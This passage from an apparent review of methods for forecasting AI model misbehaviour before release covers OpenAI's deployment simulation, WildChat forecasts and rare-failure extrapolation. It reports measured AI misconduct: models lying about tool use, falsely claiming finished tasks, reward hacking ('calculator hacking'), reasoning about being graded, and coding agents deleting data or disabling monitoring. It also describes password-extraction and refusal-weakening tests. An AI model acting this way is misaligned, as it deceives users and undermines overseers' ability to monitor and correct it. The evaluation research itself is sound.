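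The new model writes only one reply, so the simulation leaves out anything that develops over several turns, such as a user getting a partly harmful answer and pushing for more. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### The conversations and the baselines

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the rest from GPT-5.4. All were from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with attached files, and anything from the coding tool Codex or the developer API. The main results therefore describe consumer text chat and may not hold for a model working inside a company's systems.

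Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. One of the nine measures how often the model's private reasoning mentions that it is being tested.

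GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all harassment, it halves both the forecast and the observed rate, and the forecast still looks accurate. The study therefore shows how well OpenAI can predict the rates its grader finds, which may differ from the true rates. Many of the deception categories also depend on the grader reading the model's reasoning, so both rates would fall together if a future model's reasoning no longer revealed its intentions.

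Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two baselines. The first used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test, which consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This test covers nine of the forbidden-content categories, and the researchers converted its results into predicted rates with the fitted formula described in the previous section. The second baseline covered all 20 categories and used the previous model's observed rate as the prediction.

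### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Three releases and the nine categories in the older Challenging Prompts test gave 27 cases to compare. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Across all 27, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

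The gap of five cases comes from two categories. Three of the cases concern extremism, where no model failed any prompt on the older test, so that test could not show any change. The other two concern help with violent crime. The simulation had an advantage on extremism because it drew on enough ordinary conversations to detect differences that a small test had missed. But these 13 cases are too few, and too closely related, to show how large the advantage is in general. Nine of them also come from the retrospective work on earlier models. In the four cases from GPT-5.4, the simulation was right in all four and the older test was right in two.

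### Predicting the rate itself

The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
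| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The real rate was about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

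Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This mostly reflects the large and lasting differences between categories. Made-up facts are dozens of times more common than extremism in every recent model, so any forecast that keeps the categories in roughly the right order will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

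The preregistered comparison used the log score to evaluate predicted rates. The simulation's predictions scored better than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the study found no evidence for its main hypothesis that the simulation would do better.

The average depended heavily on a few categories, because common misbehaviours carry much more weight in this score. The simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on made-up facts, and its loss on calculator hacking left it behind overall. Without made-up facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. There is some reason to distrust that category. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal information was causing false positives there, and it later described the grader for made-up facts as less precise.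 However, dropping the category after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of preregistration.

Williams and colleagues give two explanations for the result. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made the previous rates hard to beat, and the simulation had a built-in bias that mattered most where little had changed. They point out that the simulation was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times. It was closer in three of the other nine.

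This comparison is less favourable to the simulation than it looks, because selecting the categories that changed a lot guarantees that the previous rate will do badly on them. Nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. A fairer test selects the categories where the simulation predicted a large change. In eight categories, its predicted rate differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the prediction was closer to the rate observed after release in four of them. A developer who saw a large predicted change in March would therefore have had little reason to trust it over the old rate.

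The simulation forecast more accurately than the Challenging Prompts test, coming closer to the real rate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The test's forecast was far too low for help with non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt in that category, where GPT-5.2 had failed about 8%, so the formula forecast only 0.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.3, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

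### When OpenAI made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues scored three versions of the GPT-5.4 comparison. The table shows the number of categories in which the simulation scored better than each baseline.

| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March 2026 | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised 20 April, after release | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
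| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The March forecasts beat neither baseline by a statistically significant margin. The paper describes them as made before the release, but two dates suggest that the release came a day before the forecasts were registered. OpenAI dated the model's system card 5 March, and the paper's measurement window, which was to open seven days after the release, began on 12 March. The discrepancy hardly matters for the results, since the window had not yet opened when the forecasts were registered.

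In April, the researchers made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They kept the same categories, window, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the real-use results until the next day. With these forecasts, the simulation clearly beat the Challenging Prompts test.

The researchers then found two mistakes, both favouring the simulation. They had set up the Challenging Prompts estimates incorrectly and entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the first mistake weakened the result against Challenging Prompts from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047. Because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they caution against treating the final figure as confirmation of the hypothesis. To their credit, they reported all three versions, including the one that made their method look worst.

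The April forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes, so they are much stronger evidence than the retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But they could not have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, because the public had already been using the model for more than six weeks. Users' complaints or routine monitoring during those weeks could also have shown the developers which parts of the simulation were unrealistic, though there is no sign that this happened. The April result shows that an improved simulation can produce useful forecasts, but not that OpenAI had such forecasts before the release.

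Short accounts of the study leave most of this out. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" without mentioning the revision. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* repeats the figures of 92% and 54% for predicting the direction of change (12 and seven cases out of 13), but does not mention the failure to beat the previous model's rates.

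### The forecasts published at release

OpenAI had also published forecasts for the 11 forbidden-content categories on the day of the release, in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), using a pilot version of the method. These may differ from the registered forecasts, and OpenAI later changed how it made the measurements, so they can be compared only roughly with the rates in the paper.

The observed rate was higher than the published forecast in 10 of the 11 categories. It was 110 per 100,000 for sexual content, against a forecast of 47, and 32 per 100,000 for emotional reliance, against a forecast of about 10. The card's figures implied the right direction of change in only four categories. OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower than its forecasts, because other safeguards in ChatGPT would stop some of the model's bad replies.

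In the card, OpenAI claimed from these estimates that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". In the paper's measurements of both models, hate roughly doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, emotional reliance rose by a factor of 2.5, lying about tools and calculator hacking more than tripled, and extremism rose about fivefold from a very low level. Whether the claim failed depends on what "very significant" means, which OpenAI did not define. If it means a doubling, there were five failures, though a reader who cares about the absolute numbers might count none, since even lying about tools occurred in only about 0.2% of replies.

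### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / observed rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / observed rate).

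The first ratio compares two simulated rates, so it isolates the effect of the change in conversations. The second compares a simulated rate with the real one on the same traffic, so it isolates the effect of the unrealistic setting. The two effects can partly cancel out. If using old conversations doubles a forecast and the unrealistic setting halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulation underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, so the setting must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed. The behaviour also involves a web browser, and the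 difficulty of reproducing searches faithfully may also have contributed.

Changes in traffic still matter. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also updating its instructions to the models during that time. The sample of GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, about a month before the release of GPT-5.4, and the researchers now think using only the most recent conversations might have worked better. A model with very different abilities would be a bigger problem, because people might use it for things they had never asked the previous model to do.

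### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

A rate forecast covers only the misbehaviours on the list. The audit in the third step is meant to find the others, and calculator hacking is its only test case. The researchers knew of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT over the period. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. When the researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known in advance. One success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of how many others the audit would catch.

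The researchers audited real conversations after GPT-5.4's release and found no new misbehaviour. They had calculated a detection limit of about 0.003% of conversations, below which the audit could miss a new behaviour. This limit assumes that the audit always recognises a behaviour that appears at least 10 times in the sample. At a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there were up to 10 such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%.

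This limit assumes perfect recognition, which the study did not test. If the audit had even a 20% chance of overlooking a behaviour that appeared 20 times, the chance of a miss would be far above 5%. A rate of 0.003% is also not very rare for a product used on this scale. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies could easily escape the audit but would occur 10,000 times in a billion replies.

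OpenAI says the method can measure the rate of behaviours that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages, and recommends red-teaming for rarer ones. The method is also poorly suited to deliberate attacks, even common ones, because attackers adapt to the new model while the simulation replays what people tried on the previous one.

### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Replaying real conversations should help, since they contain few signs of a test.

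Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, using real conversations, simulated ones and a set of traditional tests. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others are overseeing or grading it.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
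|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Remarks on an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. The first measure was the share of conversations that the model judged to be tests, which was 5.1% for the simulated ones. The model usually recognised the traditional tests by obvious features, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

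In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and it might notice the difference in style. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring, because when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being tested in 2.7 replies per 100,000, close to the 2.2 later observed in real use.

The finding weakens one common objection to pre-release testing, at least for ordinary chat. It may not apply to dangerous situations that are rare in normal use, because testers would still have to stage them, and these staged situations can look artificial.

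### Simulating agents that use tools

Simulation is harder for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending requests over the internet. A single task can involve hundreds of actions, and each may depend on files that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

The researchers therefore used a second AI model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. They tested the approach on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. Another model then saw the real and simulated versions of the same task and had to pick out the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra material and 49.5% of the time when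 it had all of it, which is about what one would expect if the two versions were indistinguishable. The researchers had improved both the simulator and the judging model over eight rounds, so 49.5% may be somewhat optimistic for new tasks.

In July 2026, OpenAI used this method to forecast how a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would behave as a coding agent inside the company. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring, than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. This match is encouraging because agents can do more damage than chatbots. But it is weaker evidence than a blinded forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from internal use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warns that internal use differs from customer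 use.

### Using public conversations instead

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations, so outsiders need a substitute. One candidate is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to earlier OpenAI models and agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each continue 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to settle a release decision.

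A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. The study also showed that old conversations can reveal new faults. WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the models originally in those conversations had never behaved that way.

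WildChat was much less useful for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks. In the six categories most relevant to agents, errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. The conversations are also short. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Another obstacle for outsiders is that companies usually hide their models' full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact, the error roughly tripled, which makes sense because the final answer alone may not show that the model was unsure.

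Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an auditing tool developed by Anthropic, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether WildChat picks up something that also predicts serious misbehaviour or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse. The agreement also doesn't show that either ranking matches real use, since nobody outside the other companies can see how their models behave with customers.

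### Later releases

The best way to strengthen this evidence would be to repeat the exercise with each new model. OpenAI published a second set of forecasts, for GPT-5.5, in April 2026, warning that the method was experimental and that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By July, OpenAI said it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to prioritise such checks for future system cards. One solution would be to keep the old software and grader and run both on the new conversations, even after building something better.

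The July card did include a test of the simulation's realism, in which GPT-5.5 answered messages from its own past conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Unlike the equivalent test for GPT-5.4, this one ran before the new model's release, so readers had some idea in advance of how far to trust the forecasts. The test cannot reveal errors that arise when people use the new model differently.

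For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared two simulations so that any bias they shared would largely cancel out. It forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It also forecast falls of about 40% in bad responses on mental health and about 30% in false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of categories. In 20 comparisons, chance alone could produce about two significant results, so some of these predicted changes may not be real.

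OpenAI released updated versions of the models in August. The accompanying card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on deployment simulation, but it includes another case in which a deliberately difficult test and real use gave different results. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor, with the share of acceptable replies falling from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses on that subject in experiments with real users and said it would investigate the difference.

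## Experiments that predict rare failures from small samples

Deployment simulation cannot measure behaviours much rarer than one in 200,000 messages, but people send language models billions of queries a day. To estimate rarer failures, researchers extrapolate from small tests. They check their methods by randomly splitting a large set of prompts into a small "evaluation" part and a large "deployment" part. They use the evaluation part to predict the model's worst behaviour in the deployment part, then compare the prediction with what the model did there.

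In this kind of experiment, researchers randomly split one collection of prompts into a small sample and a larger one, then run the same model on both. This tests only the jump in scale, for instance from 1,000 prompts to 100,000. It cannot show what happens when new users arrive or attackers invent a new technique. But researchers can repeat the experiment with many random splits, and nobody knows the outcome of a new split in advance.

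### Extending a line from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested forecasts of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their method relies on the variation in a model's answers to the same request, which it might refuse 9,999 times and comply with once. A prompt's **elicitation probability** is the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour being tested. This probability is informative even when a test finds no failures. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance is closer to causing a failure than one with a 1 in a billion chance, even though a single try of either would almost certainly produce a refusal.

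The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every evaluation prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 prompts, about 1 in 1,000 reaches the highest score and 1 in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line relating the score to ln n, where 1 in n prompts scores at least that high.
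5. Extend the line to the number of deployment prompts, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the line passes through the two measured values in this invented example.

| Rarity of prompt | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | forecast |

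The score rises by about 0.41 with each tenfold increase in rarity. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest had a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, but the riskiest of 100,000 should have a chance of about 1.7%. This forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the riskiest prompt in the test had a 0.003% chance instead of 0.01%, the forecast would fall to 0.3%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. For many distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, and the Gumbel pattern produces a line like this. Jones and colleagues argue informally that the Gumbel pattern should apply here, but the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts perform.

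They also use the line to forecast the share of prompts that will exceed a threshold, and the chance that at least one of n prompts will produce the behaviour when each is answered once. That chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to produce the behaviour. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

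For the misuse tests, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The researchers compared the line, which is fitted to the highest ten scores, with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

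| Result | Line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the riskiest prompt that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error for the riskiest prompt | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Typical error for the share of prompts above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Typical error for the chance of at least one failure | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

These typical errors are averages on a logarithmic scale. The bell curve is especially inaccurate for the share of prompts above a threshold, because slightly underestimating the worst scores leads to greatly underestimating how many prompts reach them.

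The line's forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the misuse tests that went from 900 prompts to 90,000. The overall average error was a factor of 50, so the 28% of forecasts that were not within a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Such errors often matter little because the probability of any one exact sentence is usually tiny. In absolute terms, the average error was below two percentage points.

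A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the riskiest deployment prompt would be no worse than the riskiest evaluation prompt. In three quarters of the cases where the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in evaluation but above 50% in deployment, the forecast had been above 50%. That hit rate is useful, but it does not measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

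The researchers also tested for misalignment by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself elsewhere. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, for these tests. The forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When the researchers combined answers in groups of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does in open-ended situations.

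The forecasts were only modestly useful for deciding whether to spend a fixed budget on many attack prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Following them led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the choice that was more often right. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The deployment sets were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets, so these results don't establish that the line stays straight at billions of queries. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, says that evaluating how well they extrapolate is "extremely difficult in practice". Anyone with enough data to check a forecast at full scale would have little need to extrapolate.

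### When the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt

The line forecasts well only if the scores keep rising in a straight line and the sample includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses what happens when each assumption fails.

Even when both assumptions hold, the forecast tends to be somewhat too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity varies by chance and is greater on average when measured on a logarithmic scale. This makes the line too steep, which may help explain why only 34% of the forecasts in the misuse tests were too low. If the scores curve away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low.

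The forecast can be far too low when the sample lacks a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about 100. The fitted line would then describe only ordinary prompts, and a better fitting method would not help if those prompts carry no information about the unusual ones.

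Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on 85,601 prompts that the public WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would start its reply with an offensive word. For each of 11 open models, they used a sample of 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability in a large set, and repeated this 200 times for each size of the large set. The typical forecast was too low for all 11 models at some of the sizes. At the size where each model's forecasts were worst, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

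These results look much worse than the ones for Claude, but they came from a very small sample of 44. The Claude prompts on each topic also came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than prompts from thousands of real users. Sample size can affect whether forecasts are too high or too low. In a related test on one of the 11 models, forecasts for a set ten times larger than the sample were too low on average when the sample had 1,000 prompts, but too high when it had 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore cannot assume that the 34% figure applies to its own model and users.

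Forecast errors can be larger when the deployment prompts come from a different source than the evaluation prompts. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. When the evaluation sample contained only the mildest attempts and the deployment set contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two populations of prompts can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases at a large enough scale, because only a few prompts may account for the difference.

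### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small sample and a large deployment set, measured how far the highest deployment scores were from the forecast line, and adjusted the model to reduce the gap.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one early version, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore blocked any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's risk score.

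In the password experiment, about 0.3% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. A sample of 44 usually contained none, while the deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The new training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 (about eight in the error itself), compared with less than six for ordinary training against leaks. In a simple game where an agent must avoid traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than just training the agent to play well. But when the researchers also corrected each forecast using errors from the training data, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for just training the agent to play well.

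The evidence from WildChat, a dataset of real users' prompts, is weaker. The first attempts damaged the models so badly that most of their replies consisted of asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those results as evidence for the method. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

A model might also learn to look safe on the measure used in training without being safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply instead of at the start. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from one model before and after training. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none after.

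The largest model trained in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training also requires risk scores for large sets of prompts, so a developer still has to test at large scale. It is most useful to a developer that expects to make many later forecasts from small samples. Because the training changes the model, it cannot improve a forecast for a model already in use unless the developer replaces that model.

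### Deliberately testing risky inputs

**Importance sampling** avoids extrapolation by testing risky cases more often than they occur in real use, then giving those results less weight to compensate. Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes up 1 in 100,000 real queries but half of a 1,000-run test. If 300 runs fail, all on prompts of this kind, each failure gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is 300 × 0.00002/1,000, or 6 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need hundreds of thousands of runs to find a few such failures.

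Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate how often very small language models produce rare outputs. They chose outputs that occurred for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and established the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. When limited to 65,536 runs, importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

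The calculation requires knowing how common each kind of input is in real use. Wu and Hilton knew this because they generated their inputs with a fixed formula, but nobody has such a formula for the questions people will ask a chatbot. Testers must also be able to find the inputs that cause failures. If a model misbehaves only when the input contains a secret password, and the testers never guess it, importance sampling will give an estimated risk of zero.

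A model can also fail on a familiar prompt because its answers vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. If testers ask each question only once, a model may therefore refuse every request and still give harmful answers when asked many more times.

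To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it requires an AI judge that reliably recognises harmful answers, and access to the model's weights, which companies rarely give outsiders.

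An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. The researchers had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded prompts to accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. They also split the prompts at random, so different wordings of the same request probably ended up in both sets. Keeping all the wordings of a request in the same set would have tested whether the method can predict a model's response to new requests.

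Weighted estimates can be badly wrong if the unsafe version of a model fails in different ways from the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this problem when testing for code that could contain several kinds of security flaw. Their method exaggerates the difference between a model before and after safety training until failures become common. It then uses those failures to estimate the original rate by both weighting and extrapolation. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs both versions of the model, so it suits developers better than outside testers.

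Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately producing severe failures may itself be dangerous, especially if the model can act on real systems. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model instead of building an unsafe version, and devote more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. The test can still produce harmful answers, so it needs the same precautions as testing an unsafe version.

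*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders can use to study closed models, because it needs only the model's replies. The researchers used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. However, the method generates artificial prompts from a mathematical formula, and the estimates change substantially with the formula. The researchers present the estimates as a way to compare models, not as a measure of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

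### Multiplying a failure rate by the number of queries

The simplest forecast multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. If 2% of answers fail, 100,000 similar queries should produce about 2,000 failures. Broadwater (2026) recommends this calculation in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, after asking a model the same questions many times.

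The prediction holds only for requests similar to those tested. Broadwater's main test used 90 prompts chosen for their safety risks, so its failure rates should be multiplied by the number of such requests, not by a chatbot's total traffic. The settings and safeguards must also stay the same. The expected total does not depend on failures being independent, but a developer who assumes independence may be far too confident that the actual total will be close to it.

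Repeated answers to the same prompt also give less information than the same number of independent answers. Broadwater collected 9,000 answers per model, 100 for each prompt. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective sample size would make these 9,000 answers equivalent to about 180 independent ones. Getting much more information would require new prompts, because more answers to the same 90 would hardly help.

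The definition of failure can change which model looks safer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave gibberish in 6.1% of its answers and Google's Gemma 3N almost never did, so counting gibberish as a failure mainly raises OpenAI's total. Gemma failed to refuse in another 14.1% of cases where the judge did not label the answer harmful, and these add to its total only if every non-refusal counts as a failure.

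Multiplying the test failure rate by the number of real queries also gives no useful forecast when the test finds no failures. After 2,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.15% under the 3/n limit, or 1.5 million failures in a billion queries. Extending a line fitted to the riskiest test prompts could give a more informative estimate, but it assumes that the riskiest prompts in real use resemble those in the test.

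A developer could test that assumption after release. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. The developer could make a forecast from the first week's conversations and compare it with the failures seen in the following month. This check would include new users and new attacks, which a random split leaves out.

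## Claims of resistance to jailbreaks and what later testers found

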